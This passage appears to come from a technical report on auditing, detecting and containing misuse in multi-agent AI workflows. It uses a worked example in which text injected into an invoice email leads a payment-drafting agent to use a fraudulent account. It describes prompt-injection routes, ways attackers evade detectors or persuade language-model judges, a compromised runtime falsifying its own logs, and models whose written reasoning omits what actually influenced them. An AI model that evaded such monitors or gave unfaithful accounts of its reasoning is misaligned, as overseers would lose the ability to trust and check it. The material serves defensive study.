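3. The runtime puts the hash into a record with the agent instance, the deployer, the creation and expiry times, a random number for one-time use, and a reference to the payment drafter's record.
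4. The runtime signs the record with the bank's key.

The language model doesn't have the key and can't fill in any of these fields. Text injected into the bank's agent could change the answer, but it couldn't make the runtime sign a hash of something else.

To verify the answer, the company looks up the bank's public key in a list of approved deployers and checks that nobody has revoked it. It then checks the signature and expiry time, recalculates the hash from the bytes it received, and rejects the record if it has seen the random number before. If every check passes, the bank would have to argue that someone stole its key or tampered with its runtime.

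For the question about the hand-off, Liu and Yu compare three ways to build an *ancestry record*, which links each agent to the one that gave it the task:

| Design | What the new record is tied to | Who signs a hand-off between deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Linked list | A hash of the parent's record | The child's deployer |
| Merkle chain | One hash that covers all the earlier records | The child's deployer |
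| Co-signed graph | A hash of the parent's record, and every field of the child's | Both deployers |

As long as the keys stay secret, all three reveal whether somebody has inserted, removed or altered a record, or moved one from another chain. Each record also contains its depth in the chain, so a verifier can detect a shortened path.

The designs differ when a thief steals the bank's key. The thief could sign a false record of the company's drafter making a request to the bank's agent. The linked list and the Merkle chain accept this record because their formats don't include the company's signature. The co-signed graph rejects it, and Liu and Yu prove that getting around this would require forging the company's signature or finding two texts with the same hash. None of the three designs protects against a thief who has both keys, and all three let a thief with one key rewrite the latest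 hand-offs within the deployer whose key was stolen.

The joint signature covers the hash of the child's output, so the company can sign only after the bank's agent has produced its answer. If the company refuses to sign, the hand-off fails, but anything the agent did while preparing the answer has already happened. The signature is therefore better suited to proving consent afterwards than to preventing misuse. The company's signing service must be online, but the drafter doesn't need to be still running.

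The design relies on an honest runtime, secret keys, a controlled list of deployers, and a correct verifier. Agents, tool results, the network, and the submitted records can all be malicious.

Liu and Yu gave their verifier 27,000 invalid chains, and it rejected all of them. These were 1,000 repetitions of each combination of design, attack and test mode, so the result shows that the software follows its own rules, not that it would withstand an unfamiliar attack. They then ran a live workflow in which one agent found another through A2A, and the second used an MCP tool and a language model. They ran 30 tasks under each condition:

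| Evidence | Average time per task | Size of evidence | Hand-off forged with only the child's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770.8 ms | None | Nothing to check |
| Linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

The co-signed graph added 42.3 milliseconds, or 5.5%. It was faster than the linked list, which does less work, so random variation probably explains part of these differences. In another test, on Amazon servers in three data-centre zones, creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 5.0. The verifier rejected reused records, unregistered parents and revoked keys. These times exclude encrypted connections, managed key storage and the language model.

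The overhead is small enough for an agent that runs for forty seconds. The prototype's main gaps are that it can't prove the order of several outputs from one session, has no production system for replacing keys, and doesn't share used random numbers between verifiers. The live test ran on a single computer, and none of the tests involved two real organisations.

### Four hard cases

If injected text manipulates an agent but the runtime hasn't been compromised, every check passes. The company's runtime would correctly sign the drafter's request for a payment to account 7731. The signed records wouldn't prevent the altered draft, but they could help the investigator trace the number 7731. If the company kept the full messages, the investigator could use the signed hashes to confirm that the saved copies match what each agent released.

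A compromised runtime is worse, because it can sign false records. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by making the software that runs a coding agent falsify its own log. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The log's hash chain was valid in all 28. The team also kept a separate ledger of the traffic to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Checking each record against the other exposed all 28 falsifications.

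In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also exposed a bug in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, that had left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs nobody had tampered with. Reading the log carefully was much less reliable, with one AI model noticing 49% of altered records and human readers 37%.

These were short coding tasks, but the same principle applies at Maya's company, where the gateway and payment system keep their own logs. The language model provider may also have copies of the calls. In the same study, the provider's copies of 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime.

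Who signed a record also affects whom it can be used against. A record signed by the bank is good evidence against the bank, which can't easily disown it, but weak evidence in its favour. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) makes a similar point about researchers, who could certify any result they liked if they held the signing key.

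An unrecorded hand-off is the hardest of the four to detect. Suppose the bank's agent passed the account check to another agent, and the bank's runtime didn't record it. The path from Maya to the bank's agent would still pass verification, because the depth in each record counts only the agents above it. Evidence of the hand-off would have to come from the other agent's host or from a service that agent used.

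Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving a call should sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds, and the agent's operator can't forge one. But Figuera acknowledges that no services have adopted the system, and that an operator of the public log could return only some of the receipts it holds. An agent that uses no participating service leaves no receipts. If there is no independent record, the right verdict on a suspected hand-off is Zhao's "undecidable", with a note of which record is missing.

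Two organisations with no common log can still use co-signed records, since each can keep a copy and check the other's signature. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual IETF draft, proposes that each side record its own actions and pass on shared identifiers, so that an auditor on either side can understand the hand-off without access to the other's systems. For important actions, it also proposes registering the records with an independent service that issues a receipt proving that a record existed, as described in the IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*.

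Kühlewind and Birkholz don't claim to solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened. Maya's company could address it by having its payment system reject any draft that depends on the bank's check until the system receives a signed answer containing the supplier and account number. A missing record would then delay the payment instead of causing a dispute later.

### Whether an agent's stated reasons are evidence

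Before requesting the draft, the payment drafter's model might have written that the invoice gave new bank details for Northgate, so it would use account 7731. This would point an investigator directly to email m77. Kühlewind and Birkholz say an audit record could include such reasoning where a model exposes it. But the runtime's signature would show only that the model produced this explanation, not that the explanation describes what caused the action.

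Models often leave out of their written reasoning what influenced their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned a hint they had relied on less than 20% of the time. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint changes the model's answer while its written reasoning stays almost the same. The attacker's line in the invoice could work like such a hint, and the drafter might then write only that it had matched the invoice and prepared the payment.

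These studies plant hints, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found similar behaviour without them. A model that had to choose two shows from a list of 14 picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and attributed this to the show's fame. The paper classes this explanation as leaving out the cause. It gives individual examples and doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

There is a reasonable case for giving stated reasons some weight, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A model may need written steps to work out which of several part-payments match an invoice, but it doesn't need them to copy an account number. The drafter's stated reasons are therefore probably least reliable for the decision under investigation.

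Explanations can also persuade people more than they should. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) identifies this misplaced trust as the central problem, and Dai and colleagues measured a similar problem in AI models. They asked the models to read agents' logs and label which evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of such evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points.

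The company should therefore keep stated reasons in a separate field, marked as the model's own output, and check each factual statement in them against other records. If the drafter wrote that it received Northgate's number from the ledger, the company can check this against the ledger's access log and stored value.

A better way to investigate the cause is to rerun the workflow in a test environment, several times with the attacker's line in the email and several times without it. If the draft uses 7731 only when the line is present, that is stronger evidence than any explanation the model gave. The test requires the original messages and the same model version, so it may be impossible once the company has deleted their full content. The results would also show only how the workflow tends to behave, which does not quite prove what drafter 8f21 did at 10:03:41.

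## Detecting misuse when agents leave little history

Maya's company learned of the altered draft only because she noticed the account number the next morning. An automatic detector could have raised an alert sooner. It would have had more time than the payment drafter's forty seconds, because the draft does no harm until Maya releases the payment. But security software usually finds misuse by comparing an account's current behaviour with its past behaviour, and the drafter has no past behaviour to compare.

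### Why a four-minute agent has no baseline

Microsoft Sentinel, a security monitoring product, is a typical example of conventional behaviour analytics. According to Microsoft's *anomalies reference*, Sentinel builds a baseline for each user or machine from its own history, its peers and the whole organisation. For example, it would compare each of Maya's logins with what is usual for her, for other finance employees and for the company, and record an anomaly if the login were unusual enough. Microsoft says the history behind a baseline covers anything from 10 days to six months. The orchestrator runs for 4 minutes and 20 seconds, about 1/3,300 of the shortest period, and the payment drafter for much less. Neither agent's identifier will appear again, so everything these agents do is first-time behaviour, and a detector that flagged such behaviour would flag every agent the company starts.

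A detector could instead learn normal behaviour from the early part of a run and look for later changes. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tried this on synthetic sessions assembled from AgentDojo's office tasks. The detector needed 20 tool calls before it could score any. In sessions of about 20 calls, it scored only 10% of them and ranked suspicious calls above normal ones 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In sessions of about 51 calls, the ranking figure rose to between 73% and 77%. Many short-lived agents never make that many calls. If the attack arrives in the first email, the detector will also learn the attack as normal behaviour.

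### Baselines for things that last longer

The payment drafter's role, the usual shape of the workflow, Maya's account and the hand-offs between roles all outlast any one instance, so a company can build baselines for those:

| Baseline for | What it could catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A payment drafter that opens the mailbox | A harmful value in an ordinary call |
| Workflow shape | A run that creates drafts without a ledger check | An attack that follows the usual route |
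| Delegating user | A run that somebody starts at night with Maya's stolen login | Injected text in a task she really requested |
| Delegation edge (one role handing work to another) | A mail reader that starts its own agent, or a drafter with unusually broad permissions | Harmful text in a normal hand-off |

Role baselines accumulate data fastest. At 200 workflows a day, the company has records of 2,000 payment drafters after ten days. But when an operator replaces version 7 of the role with version 8, some of that history stops being relevant. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, proposes giving each baseline a version and having someone explicitly approve it. The baseline would cover the workflow's state, authorizations, communications, and required events. If the ledger check were listed as a required event, skipping it would raise an alert even in the first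 run of a new version. The proposal is conceptual and has no measured detection rate.

A strict baseline for a workflow's pattern of agent calls can flag legitimate work, which is the opposite weakness to that of a baseline for a role. The orchestrator chooses which agents to call, so it may have a good reason to call the ledger reader twice. But a looser baseline that allows calls in any order would miss many attacks.

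User baselines fill up slowly. Maya reconciles invoices once a month, so even six months of history contains only six runs. Shavit tested baselines fitted to each of 12 synthetic users' earlier sessions. The same experiment also tested a *plan check*. For this, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools before the agent starts, and writes down which tools and argument values the task should need. Ordinary code then flags any call outside the plan. With each detector set to flag 5% of normal calls, they caught these shares of the malicious ones:

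| Attack | User's earlier sessions | Plan check |
|---|---|---|
| Another person takes over the session | 24.2% | 5.3% |
| The user's behaviour gradually changes | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Injected text makes the agent call other tools | 7.2% | 76.2% |

Random flagging would catch 5% of attacks. The plan check does no better against a stolen session, because the thief's requests produce plans that fit the thief's actions. User history barely helps against injected text. A company worried about both attacks needs both detectors, and neither is strong at this threshold.

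Maya's altered draft would pass all four baselines because the usual roles ran in the usual order for the usual user. It would also pass the plan check because her request calls for draft payments without giving account numbers. Such gaps are common, since 61% of the steps in Shavit's plans left the arguments unconstrained.

The supplier, however, has a much longer history than any of the agents. If the company has paid Northgate at the account ending 2048 for years, a first payment drafted to the account ending 7731 is unusual whichever agent created it. Baselines for suppliers, mailboxes and databases therefore work even when agents are short-lived. They produce some false alarms because real suppliers change banks, but somebody should verify such a change anyway.

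A detector that scores each workflow separately can also overlook misuse that is spread across several. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) includes a scenario in which misuse of delegation spans 23 sessions, and only three messages contain parts of the attack. Each session could look harmless by itself. To catch this, the detector would have to keep some history for the user and for any memory the agents share, even after all the agents have stopped.

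### TraceAegis: rules from past tool calls

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, learn normal behaviour from the tool calls of many earlier runs. Their system takes its data from a gateway, so it doesn't need the agents' prompts or reasoning. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. For that agent, the system works like this:

1. It collects past traces that are known to be normal, with the order, inputs and outputs of the tool calls.
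2. It arranges the tools in levels. Tools that read the patient's symptoms come first, and the departments share a lower level because the agent can consult them in any order.
3. It splits each trace into smaller units. A visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department, so the order of the two no longer matters.
4. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges rules with the same sequence of tools, giving "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
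5. When a new trace arrives, the system checks whether it has seen each unit before. An unfamiliar unit makes the trace abnormal.
6. If every unit is familiar, a language model checks whether the rule's conditions hold. Sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic fails this check.

The second test agent submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had a sequence of calls the system hadn't seen. The other half had a familiar sequence with a slightly altered request or tool response, which is closer to Maya's case.

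With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic traces and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing traces. Without the learned rules, the same model caught about 78% and 76%. Liu and colleagues report precision, the share of alerts that are correct, instead of a false-alarm rate. Their figures fit a test with 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces, which would put the false-alarm rate at about 3% for the clinic and 7% for purchasing. With the smaller Gemma 3, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 36% for the clinic.

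Splitting traces into units helped the most. Without this step, DeepSeek-V3's precision on the clinic traces fell from 96.7% to 65.0%, because the rules mixed several departments.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company whose staff attacked an agent system that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacks that disturbed the sequence of steps. In one such attack, hidden text in a project's configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying the results. This test is better evidence than the synthetic traces, but staff designed the attacks for the exercise, and there is no matching count of false alarms.

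For Maya's workflow, TraceAegis would first need a shared task identifier to join the three sub-agents' calls into one trace. It would then find the usual sequence of reading the mail, querying the ledger and creating a draft. It would flag the altered draft only if the learned rule required the draft's account number to match the ledger's. A rule that required only a matching invoice would miss the change.

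The method also assumes that the past traces contain no attacks. If one does, TraceAegis will treat the attack's sequence as normal from then on, because new traces can add permitted sequences but never remove them.

### SentinelAgent: nodes, edges and paths

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, start from the system's design instead of its history. An overseeing language model follows the other agents while they run. Before the first run, it prepares as follows:

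1. It reads each agent's role, task and tools, and builds a graph of every interaction the design allows.
2. It lists the normal behaviour it expects from each role, and routes that an attack could take.
3. Security experts correct both lists and add the company's own policies.

During a run, it then makes three kinds of check:

1. *Nodes* are agents and tools. One model looks for attempts to override an agent's restrictions and for calls to tools that don't exist or don't fit the request. Ordinary rules check permissions.
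2. *Edges* are messages and tool calls. Another model checks whether a message contains instructions that conflict with the task.
3. *Paths* are sequences of edges. The system compares the route so far with its library of attack routes. If it finds a match, it repeats the node and edge checks with a stricter threshold.

If the stricter checks also find nothing, the system refers the path to a person.

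He and colleagues tested SentinelAgent on two systems. The first was an email assistant with three agents. One email made the assistant forward a message with a malicious link, and another made it disclose the owner's calendar. SentinelAgent detected both attacks. The second system was Microsoft's general-purpose Magentic-One, where instructions in a text file led one agent to run code that uploaded a private file. SentinelAgent traced that attack from the text file to the upload. These case studies show what the method can find but give no detection or false-alarm rate.

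Both attacks on the email assistant followed routes that it also uses for legitimate replies. SentinelAgent identified the attacks from the content of the messages and calls. Maya's legitimate invoices take the same route as the attack, so if that route were in the library, every workflow that passed the stricter checks would go to a person.

### MAStitch and other recent detectors

Vaknin, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, in *MAStitch* (2026), also use an agent's description as its baseline, but measure the results more thoroughly. Their method needs no training data, which makes it suitable for an agent on its first run:

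1. It divides the workflow's log into one part for each agent's run, and extracts each agent's role, tools and expected output from the software's configuration.
2. A language model called the local analyser compares each part with that agent's description. It gives the part a score from 0 to 100, where a high score means a serious anomaly, along with an explanation and a summary.
3. A second model, the global analyser, reads these results in order and estimates how likely it is that somebody has compromised the whole system.
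4. If any single score or the overall estimate reaches its threshold, MAStitch raises an alert and can stop reading.

Vaknin and colleagues tested six threats, each with 200 logs, half of them anomalous:

| Threat | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt adds misleading information | 71% | 1% |
| User's prompt breaks later processing | 90% | 0% |
| User's prompt triggers a hidden change in an agent | 86% | 1% |
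| Malicious web content | 99% | 6% |
| False documents in a database | 96% | 8% |
| The system writes insecure code | 87% | 31% |
| Average | 88.2% | 7.8% |

The web-content attack is the most similar to Maya's, since it also reaches the agents through data they read. But its pages cause repeated downloads and harmful loops, which are conspicuous in the log, while one wrong account number is much harder to notice. The insecure code is a mistake by the system, not an intrusion, and MAStitch seems poorly suited to finding it, given a false-alarm rate of 31% in that case.

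Removing the agents' descriptions lowered the average detection rate from 88.2% to 78.3%, which supports the idea that a description can substitute for history. *LumiMAS* (2025), which learns from past logs instead, averaged 78.3% detection and 31% false alarms in the same tests. It also needs retraining after major changes to the agents.

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents AScope, which combines agents' messages with operating system events. AScope builds a graph of the whole workflow, ranks the riskiest sequences, and has a language model check them for departures from the user's request, leaks of sensitive data and unauthorized gains in privilege. In ten scenarios with both kinds of data, it found 55 of the 72 agents, files and other nodes involved in attacks, with two false positives, but recovered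 only 13 of the 23 complete attack paths.

Cai and colleagues also ran AScope on 645 AgentDojo traces, this time without operating-system data. It detected 284 of the 288 successful attacks but also flagged 22.7% of the other traces. Without the extra data, AScope's more elaborate reconstruction gave no advantage over AlignmentCheck, a simpler method that has a language model compare the agent's actions with the user's request. AlignmentCheck detected the same number of attacks and flagged only 9.8% of the other traces.

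The false-alarm rates in that test measure how often each method flagged a failed attack, because every trace contained an injected instruction and the "negative" traces were the attacks that failed. A security team might well want those alerts. The test also can't show how often either method would flag a workflow that nobody had attacked.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) presents AcMAS, which examines *activations*, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, instead of logs. When agents act at different times, as Maya's do, AcMAS had an F1 score (which combines precision and detection rate) of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for methods based on graphs of the agents' interactions. AcMAS needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model from a provider usually couldn't use it.

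### How rare attacks turn good detectors into bad alerts

All these tests contain many more attacks than a working finance department would. Imagine a busier version of Maya's company, whose 200 daily workflows make 160 tool calls each, or 32,000 in total. One workflow a day contains an attack, consisting of five malicious calls. The detector catches 90% of malicious items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It could score either calls or whole workflows:

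| | Scoring calls | Scoring workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious items | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless items | 31,995 | 199 |
| True alerts per day | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| False alerts per day | 31,995 × 0.01 ≈ 320 | 199 × 0.01 ≈ 2 |
| Precision | 4.5 / 324.5 ≈ 1.4% | 0.9 / 2.9 ≈ 31% |

At ten minutes per alert, the 320 false alerts would take 53 hours of analysts' time every day. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that when attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would hardly change the precision in either column.

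The comparison makes scoring workflows look about 22 times better, but it assumes that the error rates are the same at both levels. They usually wouldn't be. The simplest workflow detector would flag any workflow that contains a flagged call. If false alarms on calls are independent, the chance that a harmless workflow contains at least one is

```
1 − 0.99^160 ≈ 80%
```

This detector would flag about 159 harmless workflows a day, and its precision would be only 0.6%. Requiring five flagged calls before raising an alert would increase precision to about 16%, flagging 2.3% of harmless workflows and catching 88% of the five-call attacks. But it would catch an attack with a single malicious call, such as one altered draft, only 7% of the time.

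False alarms on calls in the same workflow are probably not independent. At the end of the financial year, for example, one legitimate workflow might contain twenty unusual calls. But a detector that reads the whole workflow can use relationships between calls that the score for a single call doesn't capture. The error rate for workflows therefore has to be measured on workflows, rather than calculated from the error rate for single calls.

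Applying the measured rates to 200 workflows with one attack a day gives these rough results:

| Detector | False alerts per day | Precision in the test | Precision here |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic | 7 | 97% | 13% |
| TraceAegis, purchasing | 14 | 93% | 6% |
| MAStitch, average | 16 | 93% | 5% |

The detectors' precision falls because only one workflow in 200 here is an attack, compared with half of the test cases, even though the detectors are as accurate as before.

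One attack a day is also a high estimate for most companies. With one a month, even the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 60 false alerts for each attack, and only 1.5% of its alerts would be real. For half of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag at most 0.45% of harmless workflows if attacks were daily, and 0.015% if they were monthly. None of the tests above includes enough harmless workflows to establish a rate that low.

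### Statistical detectors, rules and language-model judges

The methods also differ in what they cost, how well they explain an alert, and whether an attacker can influence them:

| | Statistical detector | Fixed rule | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | LumiMAS | Shavit's plan check, once the plan exists | MAStitch |
| Running cost | About 0.09 seconds per log, plus training | About 6 millionths of a second per call, plus 3.6 seconds to write each plan | About 12.7 seconds and 60,000 tokens of text per log |
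| Explanation | Usually a score | The rule that the call broke | A written account, which may be wrong |
| Main way to manipulate it | Stay close to normal behaviour, or gradually change what it learns | Find an action that the rule doesn't cover | Put persuasive text in the data it reads |

At 200 workflows a day, MAStitch would process about 12 million tokens. At one dollar per million tokens, that would cost 12 dollars a day, far less than the analysts' time for its 16 false alerts. Speed isn't a serious obstacle for Maya's drafts either, because they wait for her approval, but it would be if the payment drafter could release payments itself. AScope took 52 to 197 seconds to analyse each scenario, depending on the model, so the drafter would have stopped long before an alert appeared.

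A judge's written explanation can save an analyst time, but it can also make a false alarm more convincing. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examines published reports by a language model that investigated logs from ordinary computers without knowing what was normal on them. The model reported a standard memory-usage command as attacker reconnaissance, and a routine software backup as an attempt to gain privileges and stay hidden. Giving the model a record of each computer's normal activity fixed this, so judges need baselines too. The paper also cites an industry survey in which the effort of interpreting alerts was a main obstacle to using such detectors, despite their almost perfect accuracy in tests.

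The most serious weakness of language-model judges is that attackers can manipulate them, because, like any model that reviews logs, they read the attacker's text too. Email m77 could include a claim that Northgate's new bank details are already approved. In the Magentic-One test, the malicious file contained a fake conversation in which the user agreed to run the code. Vaknin and colleagues and He and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could influence their overseeing models.

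Shavit reduces the risk by using a judge only for calls that the plan check has already flagged, and by giving it the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls but not what the tools returned. The judge correctly cleared 23 of 73 false alarms and wrongly cleared one of 238 malicious calls, taking about 3.6 seconds per call. But attackers can still place text in a call's arguments. Withholding the tool results also makes the judge less able to catch Maya's altered draft, because it can't establish that the account number came from the email without reading it.

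For this workflow, it is probably best to first check every call with rules that need little compute, then use baselines to rank the remaining calls, and give a judge only the few cases that need interpretation. The judge should be able to add an alert or an explanation but not cancel an alert from a rule. Otherwise, a persuasive email could get the judge to cancel an alert from the ledger comparison.

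### How far to trust the benchmarks

Most of the attacks in these studies are synthetic. Researchers make them recognisable enough to label, but real attackers have no reason to do the same. The harmless examples are often synthetic too, which matters just as much for measuring false alarms. Generated clinic visits are unlikely to include the half-finished tasks, changed requests and manual corrections that make real work look strange.

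The studies also tested few kinds of systems. Liu and colleagues used two kinds of agent in their benchmark, and Vaknin and colleagues used six applications, including a trip planner and an Instagram post writer. These results don't show that a false-alarm rate measured on a trip planner will hold in a finance department. Even between TraceAegis's two agents, the rate appears to double.

Agents change faster than the benchmarks used to test their defences. Shavit's plan check reduced the rate of successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3% on recorded runs of a model from May 2024, but it also flagged 40% of ordinary tasks. A small live trial with a newer model, GPT-5.2, had to stop before testing the defence because the model read all 20 injected instructions but followed none. Twenty runs with one well-known attack are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do, so this result doesn't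 make detection unnecessary. But detection rates from old recordings may reflect attacks that no longer work, and the attacks that still work could be harder to notice.

Shavit also didn't test attackers who know about the detector and try to avoid it. Someone who knew that Maya's company raised an alert after five suspicious calls would stop at four. Someone who knew about the plan check would change an argument instead of calling a new tool. A fixed collection of attacks can't measure how well the detector handles such attackers, because the attacks don't change in response to the defence.

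Small samples add further uncertainty. In tests for one threat, MAStitch raised no false alarms on 100 harmless logs, but a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. At Maya's company, that rate would mean six false alerts a day.

### What a convincing field test would need

A good field test would run the detector on everything a company's agents do, for long enough to include busy periods and at least one change of model or role. Two months at 200 workflows a day would provide about 12,000 workflows. A false-alarm rate of 0.45% would then produce around 54 false alerts, which is enough to measure the rate. The company should use earlier data to set the thresholds before the test begins.

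Real attacks would probably be too rare to show how well the detector works, so a separate team would have to plant some, using payments that the system can't release. Analysts shouldn't know which workflows contain them. The team should have access to the detector and time to work around it, and its attacks should include single altered values and misuse spread over several sessions. If the detector caught 45 of 50 planted attacks, the true detection rate for attacks of that kind would plausibly lie between 78% and 97%.

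The results should include the number of alerts per day, the minutes analysts spend on each, and how often the alert arrives before the payment leaves the company. Analysts should also examine a random sample of workflows that raised no alert, because otherwise the test would count any attack the detector missed as normal behaviour. The company should run the ledger comparison alongside the detector. The comparison would have caught Maya's altered draft in milliseconds, so a more expensive detector should be judged on the misuse it catches that the comparison misses.

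## From alert to containment

Suppose Maya's company runs the ledger comparison as an alarm that notifies the security team but doesn't block anything. The alarm goes off at 10:03:42, one second after the payment drafter created draft D-1182. The drafter has eight seconds left to run, and the draft is waiting for Maya's approval. *Containment* means limiting the damage from this point on, so the responder has to decide what to stop.

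### Five things a responder can stop

| Target | What stopping it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Instance: drafter 8f21 | The program makes no more calls | Its token, valid until 10:08:10, and its drafts |
| Token: c09a | The payment system refuses calls that use it | A drafter that may be able to get another token |
| Delegation edge: orchestrator to drafter | The login service gives the drafter no new tokens | Tokens it has already issued |
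| Whole chain: everything based on Maya's approval | No agent in the task gets new authority | Issued tokens and finished work, while healthy agents lose access too |
| Queued effect: draft D-1182 | The payment system won't release the draft | Agents that can create more drafts |

*Revocation* means ending a credential or delegation before it expires, so it covers the three middle rows. In this case the responder should hold the draft first, because that takes one change in one system and removes the harm even if every agent keeps running. The drafter will stop by itself before anyone could revoke its token, but the token outlives the drafter, so the responder should still revoke it.

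### Why work continues after an agent stops

Ending the orchestrator can leave orphaned sub-agents running, each with its own token. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, note that cancelling a task in MCP or A2A is a request that the other side tries to honour, so it doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks and found that in all six, a tool could still take effect after the caller had been told that the run was cancelled.

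A responder could do everything right locally and still miss an effect. Imagine that the payment drafter has put a request to reserve funds into a queue for the bank. The responder then sees three reassuring signs:

- The drafter's host confirms the cancellation. This shows that the host accepted the request, but the bank's queue may still hold the message.
- The drafter's process exits. This shows that one program has stopped, but another program will process the queue.
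- The login service revokes the drafter's token. This shows that nobody can use that token again, but the queue accepted the message while the token was valid and may never check it again.

Minutes later, the bank reserves the money.

Zhou and Zhang explain that what revocation can still prevent depends on how far the work has progressed. Revoking the mail reader's access blocks future reads of the mailbox, but the summary it already wrote stays in the orchestrator's conversation and in any shared memory. Once an agent has submitted a request, only the service handling it can stop it from taking effect. If the information has reached an outside recipient, revocation cannot bring it back. If a request has timed out, revocation blocks a retry, but the responder still has to check with the service whether the first attempt worked.

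Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that an approval can no longer cause anything new. Applied to Maya's task, it would work like this:

1. The login service gives every approval a version number. To end Maya's approval, it retires the current version and issues no more tokens under it.
2. Each system that can produce an effect, such as the payment system, sets up a *fence*. From then on, it refuses any request that depends on the retired version.
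3. Each system reports what it accepted before its fence, and which messages it sent to or received from other systems.
4. A verifier compares the reports. It returns "quiescent" if it can account for everything, "not quiescent" if something is still live, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing.

The third step matters because two systems can each report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. The verifier has to match every message sent with one received.

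In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled effect still went through when the task was only cancelled, or when the approval was retired without fences. Adding the fences blocked it, even after a restart. All 17 test cases gave the expected result, but none used a real service provider. The verdict also stays "indeterminate" if a provider can't install a fence or report its status. If that happens with the bank, the company can't certify that the task is over, but the verdict is still more accurate than treating a timeout as success.

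### The race between agent and responder

The damage an agent can do after an alert depends on how quickly revocation of its token takes effect. An agent making two calls a second can make 600 more calls if its token has five minutes left, but only 60 if revocation takes effect in 30 seconds.

Detection also takes time. If the alert arrives a minute after the misuse began, the agent has already made 120 calls. Halving the detection time would prevent 60 calls, compared with 30 for halving the revocation time.

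Withdrawing a delegation without cancelling the issued tokens is even slower. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for the agent's call rate multiplied by the sum of the token lifetime and the time the withdrawal notice takes to spread. The two times are added because the login service might issue one last token just before the notice arrives. At two calls per second, with a five-minute token and a 30-second delay, the agent could make up to 2 × 330 = 660 calls.

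A company can end a token's use in three ways:

| | Expiry | Online check | Pushed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How access ends | The token reaches its end time | The payment system asks the login service about every call | The login service notifies the payment system |
| Further calls, at two a second | Up to 600 | Only calls already in progress, or about 20 if the payment system reuses each answer for ten seconds | 60, if the signal takes 30 seconds |
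| If the connection fails | Access still ends on time | Calls stop, or continue unchecked | Access continues until the token expires |

OAuth's standard for the online check is called token introspection. Even in the busier version of Maya's company, whose agents make 32,000 tool calls a day, it would add only about one check per second over an eight-hour day. It is harder to decide what to do when the login service is down. Refusing every call stops Maya's work, while accepting them makes revocation useless during the outage.

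The OpenID Foundation has published the Shared Signals Framework for pushed signals. The login service acts as a *transmitter*, and the payment system acts as a *receiver* that subscribes to a stream of events. When the login service ends a session, it sends a signed message identifying the session and the event. The receiver checks the signature, acknowledges the message and decides how to respond, for example by refusing all tokens that belong to the session. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines common events such as a revoked session or a changed credential.

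This suits the bank better than an online check, because the bank wouldn't have to contact the company's login service for every call. But CAEP's events cover things like sessions, credentials and devices. It has no event for withdrawing a single delegation from one agent to another, so the company and the bank would have to agree on how to identify drafter 8f21 and how the bank should respond.

These methods work best together. Short expiry times limit the damage if everything else fails, online checks suit actions such as releasing money, and pushed signals can reach systems in other organisations. None of them would interrupt the payment drafter, because a revocation that starts at 10:03:42 and needs 30 seconds takes effect at 10:04:12, after the drafter has stopped. When agents are this short-lived, revocation mainly protects against someone else using their leftover credentials.

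### A shared agent with two parents

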